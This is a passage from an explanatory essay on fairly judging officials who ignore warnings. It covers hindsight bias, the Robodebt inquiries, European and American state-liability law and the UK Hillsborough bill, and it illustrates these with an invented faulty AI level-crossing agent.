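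Students who read no outcome gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. Reading a false report that the Gurkhas had won raised the estimated chance of a Gurkha victory from 21 to 38 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several events, and in all of them students gave an outcome a higher probability when they had read that it happened.

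He then tested whether people could set their knowledge aside.

| What students who knew the outcome had to do | Average rise in its estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Estimate how likely it had been | 10.8 percentage points |
| Answer as if they did not know it | 9.2 points |
| Guess what students who did not know it had answered | 8.7 points |

The last task is close to what an inquiry does when it asks what a reasonable official would have expected. Telling students to ignore the outcome made little difference.

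Knowing the result also changed which facts seemed important. Students who thought the British had won rated the importance of British officers having learned caution after early defeats at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Similarly, the February minute stands out to anyone who knows how Robodebt ended, but in 2015 it was one paper among many.

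Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT, a project that tracks replications, has a page titled *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* that lists a successful one from 2021, with 890 participants and a fairly large effect. It also lists two failures, which may be the same study. One of them, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, and only a small effect when all the comparisons were pooled. An inquiry should take the bias seriously but not assume it is always as large as in 1975.

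Even a moderate hindsight bias can make a good decision look like a mistake. In the first example about waiting, the threat had a 10 per cent chance of being real, and acting at once was right only if a real threat had more than a 47 per cent chance of striking during the wait. In Fischhoff's first experiment, telling people an outcome roughly doubled the odds they gave it, on average. A bias of that size would raise the 10 per cent to about 18 and lower the 47 per cent threshold to about 24. If a real threat had a 30 per cent chance of striking during the wait, the official was right to wait, but a reviewer with this bias would conclude that the official should have acted.

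Witnesses have the same problem with their own memories. In a related study, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, people overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. A witness at the Robodebt hearings recalled having concerns "almost immediately". That may well be true, but an email from the time would be much stronger evidence.

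Officials have a stronger case for blaming hindsight bias when the warning they received was a forecast than when it was a statement of law or fact. The 2014 advice was that averaging did not comply with the legislation, which officials could understand without knowing how the scheme would turn out. An inquiry can also reduce hindsight bias by giving former officials a set of papers from the time and asking which they would have questioned, without telling them which one led to trouble.

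### Ways to get the evidence

Parliaments can order governments to hand over documents. In November 2018 the British House of Commons demanded the full legal advice on the Brexit withdrawal agreement. Ministers offered a summary, MPs voted on 4 December that they were in contempt of Parliament, and the government published the advice the next day. That government had no majority of its own, and one with a reliable majority can usually defeat such an order. Australian ministers often refuse the Senate's orders, arguing that disclosure would harm the public interest.

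Freedom of information laws let anyone request documents, but governments can withhold whole categories of them. The laws can also discourage officials from creating records. In 2017 Australia's Department of Human Services hired the consultancy PwC to review Robodebt, then told it not to deliver the final report. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that the department feared a leak or a freedom of information request. The minister had already seen the same findings in a presentation, which was safer for the department because Cabinet confidentiality probably protected the presentation.

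None of the eight documents PwC later produced recorded that instruction. The NACC decided that it probably came from Malisa Golightly, a deputy head of the department, and not from the department's head, Kathryn Campbell. Golightly had died before the inquiries began, and Campbell denied involvement under oath. The conclusion may be right, but an email recording the instruction could have settled who gave it.

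The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations, 56 of them numbered. The unnumbered one was to repeal the freedom of information exemption for Cabinet documents, the change that would have done most to open the government's files. Rowland and colleagues say the government accepted all 56 recommendations, fully or in principle, so that total seems to exclude the unnumbered one.

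Inquiries with legal powers can find out much more. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme issued 180 notices to produce documents and received more than 958,000 documents. At one minute each, reading them all would take one person about nine working years, and the commission had less than a year, so even a powerful inquiry needs to know where to look. These powers can also make punishment harder, because witnesses who have to answer an inquiry's questions usually get some protection against having those answers used in a criminal trial, as happened with Withnell and Wilson.

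Record-keeping rules work before anyone knows there will be an inquiry. Holmes recommended standards for documenting important decisions, and said that proposals going to Cabinet should include any legal advice on whether they need a new law. Holmes also recommended that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they did not, and that the Ombudsman keep a log of communications with a department under investigation. According to the Prime Minister's department, the government had put the changes on Cabinet proposals and the Ombudsman into effect by February 2026.

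Officials can easily evade record-keeping rules by talking in person or using a private phone. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry could not recover some of Boris Johnson's WhatsApp messages from the first half of 2020. Strict rules can also lead officials to list every conceivable risk in every memo, with a future inquiry in mind. The writer can then prove they gave the warning, but the reader may not know which risk mattered.

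### A fair test for an official

A fair judgement of an official who did not act depends on how specific the warning was, who received it, what powers that person had, what other warnings competed for attention, and what reasons the person recorded at the time. The answers to these questions are very different in three cases.

| | Morrison, March 2015 | Wilson, early 2017 | Burnham, since November 2026 |
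|---|---|---|---|
| How specific the warning was | A legal problem with a particular method | The same problem, with public complaints about false debts | A general danger from AI, with no date |
| Who received it | Morrison, who approved the minute | Wilson, who took part in the reply to the Ombudsman | Burnham, who read parts of the letter to MPs |
| Power to act | Could question or withdraw the proposal | Could tell the Ombudsman the facts | Can order work across government and propose laws |
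| Competing demands | Dozens of other proposals, and two departments' assurances | Few that could justify misleading an investigator | Mostly unknown until the files are open |
| Reasons | Known mainly from later testimony | An explanation that NACC found misleading | A public plan for a cabinet committee and international principles |

Wilson is the most to blame, because answering an investigator honestly takes no spare time or foresight. Morrison's case is harder to judge because the warning was specific and he had the power to ask about it, but he had strong assurances that the departments had dealt with it.

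A missing record of reasons should count against an official only if it was reasonable to expect a record. Nobody writes a memo about each of 51 proposals that seem to be in order. But a minister who decides to wait after receiving a warning from the government's own testing institute can easily write down why. A minister who doesn't should find it harder to claim later that there was a good reason.

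Nobody can yet judge Burnham's response to the AI Security Institute's letter, but anyone who tries later will know when the letter arrived, what was in it and that he had read it. In Washington, the testing centre reports informally to the White House, which may make the same facts about a warning harder to establish.

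## What the law requires after a warning

An official can deserve blame for ignoring a warning without having broken any law. A court will usually ask whether a statute, constitution or treaty required the government to act, and an expert's recommendation is none of these. But a recommendation can be strong evidence of what the government knew, and in some countries knowing about a danger to life creates a duty to act.

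### The rubbish tip at Ümraniye

From the 1970s, four district councils in Istanbul dumped waste at a tip in Ümraniye, and people built slum houses around it without permission. In 1991 a district court asked experts to examine the site. Their report of 7 May warned that the rotting waste gave off methane, that nothing at the tip would prevent an explosion, and that the damage could be very substantial because people lived so close. The councils had the report by the end of the month. Two of them and the city council then asked a court to set it aside.

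The methane exploded on 28 April 1993, almost two years after the report. Waste engulfed more than ten houses, and 39 people died. Maşallah Öneryıldız, who lost nine close relatives, took Turkey to the European Court of Human Rights. The court enforces the European Convention on Human Rights, which now binds 46 countries, including the United Kingdom.

In *Case of Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had breached the right to life. Authorities at several levels knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to people living near a rubbish tip, so they had to take the preventive steps needed to protect them. The duty was especially clear because the authorities had set up the site themselves. At an earlier stage of the case, the *Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judges Türmen and Maruste* disagreed with the majority on the right to life but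 accepted that both mayors knew or ought to have known of the risk.

Turkey argued that the residents had built illegally. The court replied that officials had tolerated the houses for years and had taxed the people in them. It found a second breach in how Turkey dealt with the deaths. A criminal court had given the two mayors suspended fines worth less than €10 each for neglecting their duties, not for endangering lives.

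### What authorities "knew or ought to have known"

Under *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a state breaches the right to life if its authorities knew or ought to have known at the time of a real and immediate risk to life, and did not take steps within their powers that could reasonably have been expected to avoid it. In that case, a teacher obsessed with a pupil shot the boy and killed his father after months of disturbing behaviour that the police knew about. The court found no breach because it could identify no point at which the police should have recognised a real and immediate threat to life.

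The words "at the time" are meant to protect officials from being judged in hindsight. The words "ought to have known" prevent an authority from escaping responsibility by not reading a report.

In law, a risk can be "real" even if its probability is well below 50 per cent. In *Rabone v Pennine Care* (2012), a hospital had let a suicidal patient go home for two days. A psychiatrist put the risk that she would kill herself at about 5 per cent on the first day, rising to 20 per cent on the third. The UK Supreme Court held that this risk was real, and that "immediate" meant present and continuing.

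Under this test, courts must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on governments. They must also leave authorities room to choose their priorities and how to use their resources, with wide room on difficult social and technical questions. Turkey still lost, because a system to extract the gas could have worked without taking too much money from other needs.

The margin is even wider for natural disasters, but it still has limits. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), a state research institute had warned that a dam protecting the town of Tyrnyauz from mudslides was damaged. It asked officials to repair the dam or at least set up observation posts. They did neither, and mudslides killed at least eight people in July 2000. The court found a breach because Russia could not justify these omissions.

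In both cases the duty came from the Convention, and the experts' reports helped show that the authorities knew enough for it to apply. A report recommending a new advisory board would not have created that duty. The AI Security Institute's letter to Burnham probably wouldn't meet the test, because it describes a general danger without naming a system, a likely date or a group of people at risk.

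### American law on failures to protect

In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution generally does not require a state to protect people from private violence, even when officials know about the danger. Social workers in Wisconsin had received repeated reports that a father was abusing his four-year-old son, but they left the boy with him. The father then beat the boy so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage.

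People can seek damages from the federal government only where Congress allows it. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 permits many claims over federal employees' carelessness. But it excludes claims based on performing, or failing to perform, a "discretionary function", "whether or not the discretion involved be abused".

The Supreme Court set out a two-step test for this exception in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). Kevan Berkovitz had caught polio from an oral vaccine as a baby, and his family said regulators had licensed the vaccine without receiving the test data their own rules required.

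1. Did the employee have a choice? If a statute, regulation or policy specifically prescribed what to do, the exception does not apply.
2. If there was a choice, was it the kind that involves public policy, such as weighing safety against cost?

The family's claim could proceed because they alleged that regulators had broken a fixed rule.

In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the court made the second step much easier for the government. Federal regulators had become closely involved in running a struggling Texas savings institution, and a major shareholder sued for $100 million. The court held that the exception covers everyday management as well as high-level planning. It also held that a judge should ask whether a decision was "susceptible to policy analysis", whatever the official was thinking, so a government can win even if nobody considered policy.

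The Hurricane Katrina litigation shows how far this protection reaches. The Army Corps of Engineers had built a shipping channel near New Orleans and left its banks unprotected from erosion for decades. The channel grew to about three times its planned width, and the wetlands that helped shield nearby levees disappeared. In 2009, four years after the hurricane, a federal judge found that the Corps had known about the danger and been negligent. He awarded several plaintiffs about $720,000 in total.

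A panel of three appeal judges upheld the award in March 2012. Six months later the same judges withdrew their opinion and ruled for the government. The Corps had misjudged some of the science, but the exception applied because there was also evidence that policy considerations had contributed to its delay in armouring the banks. Another law, which gives the government immunity for damage from floodwater, blocked separate claims over the failure of the city's drainage canals.

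### Suits over unreasonable delay

Americans can also sue to make an agency act, without asking for damages. The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed".

*Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) limits these suits. An environmental group sued to make the Bureau of Land Management do more to protect potential wilderness areas from off-road vehicles. The law required the bureau to preserve the land but let it choose how. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a judge can compel only a discrete action that an agency is legally required to take. A court could therefore order an agency to issue a rule that Congress had required, but not to deal with the risks of AI in general.

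Even when the law requires an agency to act, the agency may have good reasons for being slow. Courts judge the delay by the six "TRAC factors" from *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984). *In re A Community Voice* (2017) is one of the rare cases in which these factors led a court to order action. Community groups had petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 2009 to tighten its standards for lead in household dust. The EPA granted the petition that year but had not even proposed a rule eight years later.

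| TRAC factor | How it applied to lead dust |
|---|---|
| The time taken must follow a rule of reason | Eight years was too long |
| Congress may have indicated how fast the agency should act | There was no fixed deadline, but Congress had treated lead as urgent |
| Delay is less tolerable when health is at stake | Lead can permanently harm children's brains |
| Faster action may displace more important work | The EPA did not show that it would |
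| Courts consider whose interests the delay harms | Children were still breathing and swallowing the dust |
| The agency need not have acted in bad faith | The groups did not have to prove any |

The EPA argued that it had promised only to begin a process and had no duty to finish it. Two of the three judges disagreed and ordered a proposal within 90 days and a final rule a year after that. In 2019 the agency cut the limit for lead dust on floors from 40 to 10 micrograms per square foot. The groups sued again, and in 2021 the same appeals court found the new standards inadequate too. A suit over delay can force an agency to decide, but the claimants may have to sue again if the decision is bad.

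The EPA's acceptance of the petition helped the groups win. Anyone can formally petition a federal agency for a rule, and the agency must answer within a reasonable time. An expert whose advice has led to no action may therefore gain more legal leverage by turning it into a petition, provided some agency has the power to issue the rule. Many proposals about frontier AI call for rules that no agency has the power to issue.

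### Misfeasance and negligence in Britain

Misfeasance in public office is the abuse of public power in bad faith. It is a tort, a civil wrong for which a court can award damages. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, set out its elements in *Three Rivers District Council v Bank of England* (2000). Thousands of depositors who had lost money when the bank BCCI collapsed accused the Bank of England of licensing BCCI and leaving it open despite knowing about its problems.

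A claimant has to show that a public officer intended to harm them, or knew that an act was unlawful and would probably harm people like them. Reckless indifference to both the illegality and the harm is enough, but carelessness is not. A failure to act counts only if the officer consciously decided not to act. The BCCI claim went to trial in 2004, and the liquidators abandoned it the following year after 256 days in court.

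Evidence about an official's state of mind often emerges only through an inquiry. In 2025, Australia agreed to pay another A$475 million over Robodebt after the victims' lawyers used the Royal Commission's evidence to allege misfeasance. Because the case settled, no court ruled on that allegation.

A public authority can be negligent without acting in bad faith, but English law rarely makes it liable for failing to protect people from a danger it did not create. In *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley* (2024), a driver who had crashed on black ice told the police about it. Officers put up a warning sign, then took it away and left with the ice still there. Another driver died in a collision soon afterwards. The Supreme Court rejected his widow's claim because the officers had not made the road more dangerous than they found it.

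### The duty of candour

The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, often called the Hillsborough Law, would require British officials to be open with inquiries. It is named after the football stadium where a crush in 1989 killed 97 Liverpool fans. Police covered up their own mistakes and blamed the fans. Burnham introduced an earlier version in 2017 as a backbench MP, but it lapsed when Parliament dissolved for that year's election.

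The present bill is also taking longer than expected. The Commons approved it unanimously on 14 July 2026, after a dispute over how it should apply to the intelligence services. In *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, Lawless (2026) expected the House of Lords to approve it within weeks. The Lords held its main opening debate on the bill on 1 September (Alton, 2026, *The Hillsborough Bill*), and UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* still listed it in the Lords on 26 November. ExecProsec expects a vote on 7 December about extending one of the new offences to MPs and peers, according to its campaign page *Include all lawmakers under the Hillsborough Law*.

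Under the duty of candour, officials would have to tell an inquiry or inquest if they had relevant information. When the person in charge directed them to help, they would have to hand it over, point out anything especially important and correct earlier mistakes, without favouring their own position. The duty would also cover some contractors, so a company that supplied a public body with a faulty AI system might have to comply. According to Vaz, in *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)*, the government plans to extend the duty to important ombudsman investigations, which would cover the kind of deception seen in Robodebt.

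The bill includes four main offences. The clause numbers below come from the UK Parliament text of July, before the Lords committee stage.

| Clause | Conduct | Maximum prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Breaching the duty of candour, intending to impede an inquiry or, for most parts of the duty, being reckless about it | 2 years |
| 12 | Misleading the public through seriously improper dishonesty | 2 years |
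| 13 | Using public office, or failing to use its powers, for a seriously improper benefit or to harm someone | 10 years |
| 14 | Breaching a duty to prevent death or serious injury, intentionally or recklessly | 14 years |

None of them makes it a crime simply to ignore a warning. Clause 14 comes closest, but according to the Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026), it covers only people whose role inherently includes a duty to protect others, such as firefighters and police officers. The notes also exclude honest mistakes and finely balanced operational decisions.

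Clause 13 could apply more widely within a ministry. A "benefit" includes protecting someone's reputation, so an official who hid an AI test result to spare a minister embarrassment might commit the offence. A jury would have to decide whether a reasonable person would call that seriously improper.

### One invented warning under each rule

Suppose a transport ministry runs a railway where an AI agent controls the barriers at 40 level crossings. In January a government testing institute warns the ministry in writing that the agent sometimes raises the barriers too early when two trains pass close together. The institute recommends returning to the old signals, which would be cheap, until the supplier fixes the fault. A senior official replies "noted", and the ministry does nothing for a year. The next February, a train hits a car at one of the crossings and kills four people.

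| Legal action | Probable result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| European claim under the right to life | Succeeds | The ministry knew of a specific danger from its own system and had a cheap remedy |
| English negligence claim | Succeeds | The ministry's own system created the danger |
| American claim for damages | Fails, though courts differ | No rule required the ministry to switch off the agent |
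| American suit over delay, filed before the crash | Fails | No law required the ministry to act on the recommendation |
| English misfeasance claim | Fails | "Noted" does not prove that the official knew inaction was unlawful |
| British prosecution under clause 14 | Fails | The official's job probably carries no inherent duty to protect the public |
| British prosecution under clause 5 | Fails, unless officials obstruct an inquiry | The duty of candour does not require anyone to act on a warning |

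The American damages claim is the hardest to predict. The government would argue that deciding whether to switch off the agent meant weighing safety against train delays, which is a policy choice under *Gaubert*. But in *Coulthurst v. United States* (2000), a federal appeals court allowed a prisoner injured by faulty gym equipment to argue that an inspector had been lazy or inattentive, which is not a policy choice. On that reasoning, the families might have a stronger claim if the official had forgotten the warning than if the official had considered it and decided to wait.

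The suit over delay is the only one in the table that could have prevented the crash. It could succeed only if a law required the ministry to do something specific. A formal petition would at least oblige an American agency to answer, but a court might not consider a year's wait unreasonable.

If a private company ran the crossings and the ministry could only regulate them, the English negligence claim would probably fail for the same reason as in *Tindall*. The European claim could still succeed, because the duty to protect life also covers dangerous private activities, but the ministry's choices would be easier to defend.

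If the institute had warned only that advanced AI might escape human control within a few years, almost every legal claim would fail, because nobody could identify the people at immediate risk or point to a cheap measure that would have removed the danger. Warnings about the worst potential harms can therefore be the hardest to enforce in court.

### The argument over immunity

The main argument for immunity is that courts should not set policy. A judge sees the people harmed by one decision, but not those who would have suffered if the government had spent the money elsewhere. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court wrote that Congress wanted to prevent "judicial second-guessing" of policy decisions through claims for damages. The case arose from an aircraft fire near Paris that killed 123 people. Regulators had approved the type of plane after checking only some of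 its features, and the court held that it was up to the regulators to decide how to use a limited number of inspectors.

Liability may also discourage officials from seeking warnings. If knowing about a danger creates a duty, an agency might prefer not to test its AI systems.

Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance of a fatal fault. A test would reveal the fault, but agencies that learn of one still fail to fix it in time in 30 per cent of cases. An unrepaired fault always causes an accident, with damages of £50 million if the agency is liable. If courts impose liability only for what an agency actually knew, testing exposes it to an expected cost of

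0.1 × 0.3 × £50 million = £1.5 million,

while an agency that does not test pays nothing. Testing would cut the chance of an accident from 10 to 3 per cent, but the agency's lawyers would have a reason to advise against it.

The "ought to have known" part of the European test helps to correct this. Suppose that when an untested system fails, courts find in 60 per cent of cases that the agency should have tested it. Not testing then costs

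0.1 × 0.6 × £50 million = £3 million.

Excluding the price of the test, testing is now cheaper for the agency, and remains so as long as that share is above 30 per cent. The concern that liability would discourage warnings is therefore a stronger argument against holding agencies liable only for what they actually know than against liability in general.

There is little evidence on how officials respond to the risk of liability. In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales* (2015), Lord Toulson said it was speculative whether liability in negligence would change how individual police officers behaved. He still ruled against liability, partly because nobody doubted that it would cost public money.

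The concern about judges setting policy is strongest when a warning is vague and the remedy is expensive, as with a general pause in AI development. It is much weaker in the invented level-crossing example, where the ministry had a specific warning and a cheap precaution. The European court decided *Öneryıldız* without setting Turkey's housing or waste policy. But any rule that depends on whether a warning was specific enough will lead to arguments in court, and officials may respond by treating minor warnings as urgent.

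Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring a minister to publish a decision, with reasons, within 60 days of a government testing institute's written warning that a particular system could kill people. In the United States, a similar rule for agency heads would meet the *Norton* requirement of a discrete action required by law, so a court could order an overdue decision while there was still time to prevent the harm. The official could still decide to wait, and the court would not have to judge whether waiting was wise.
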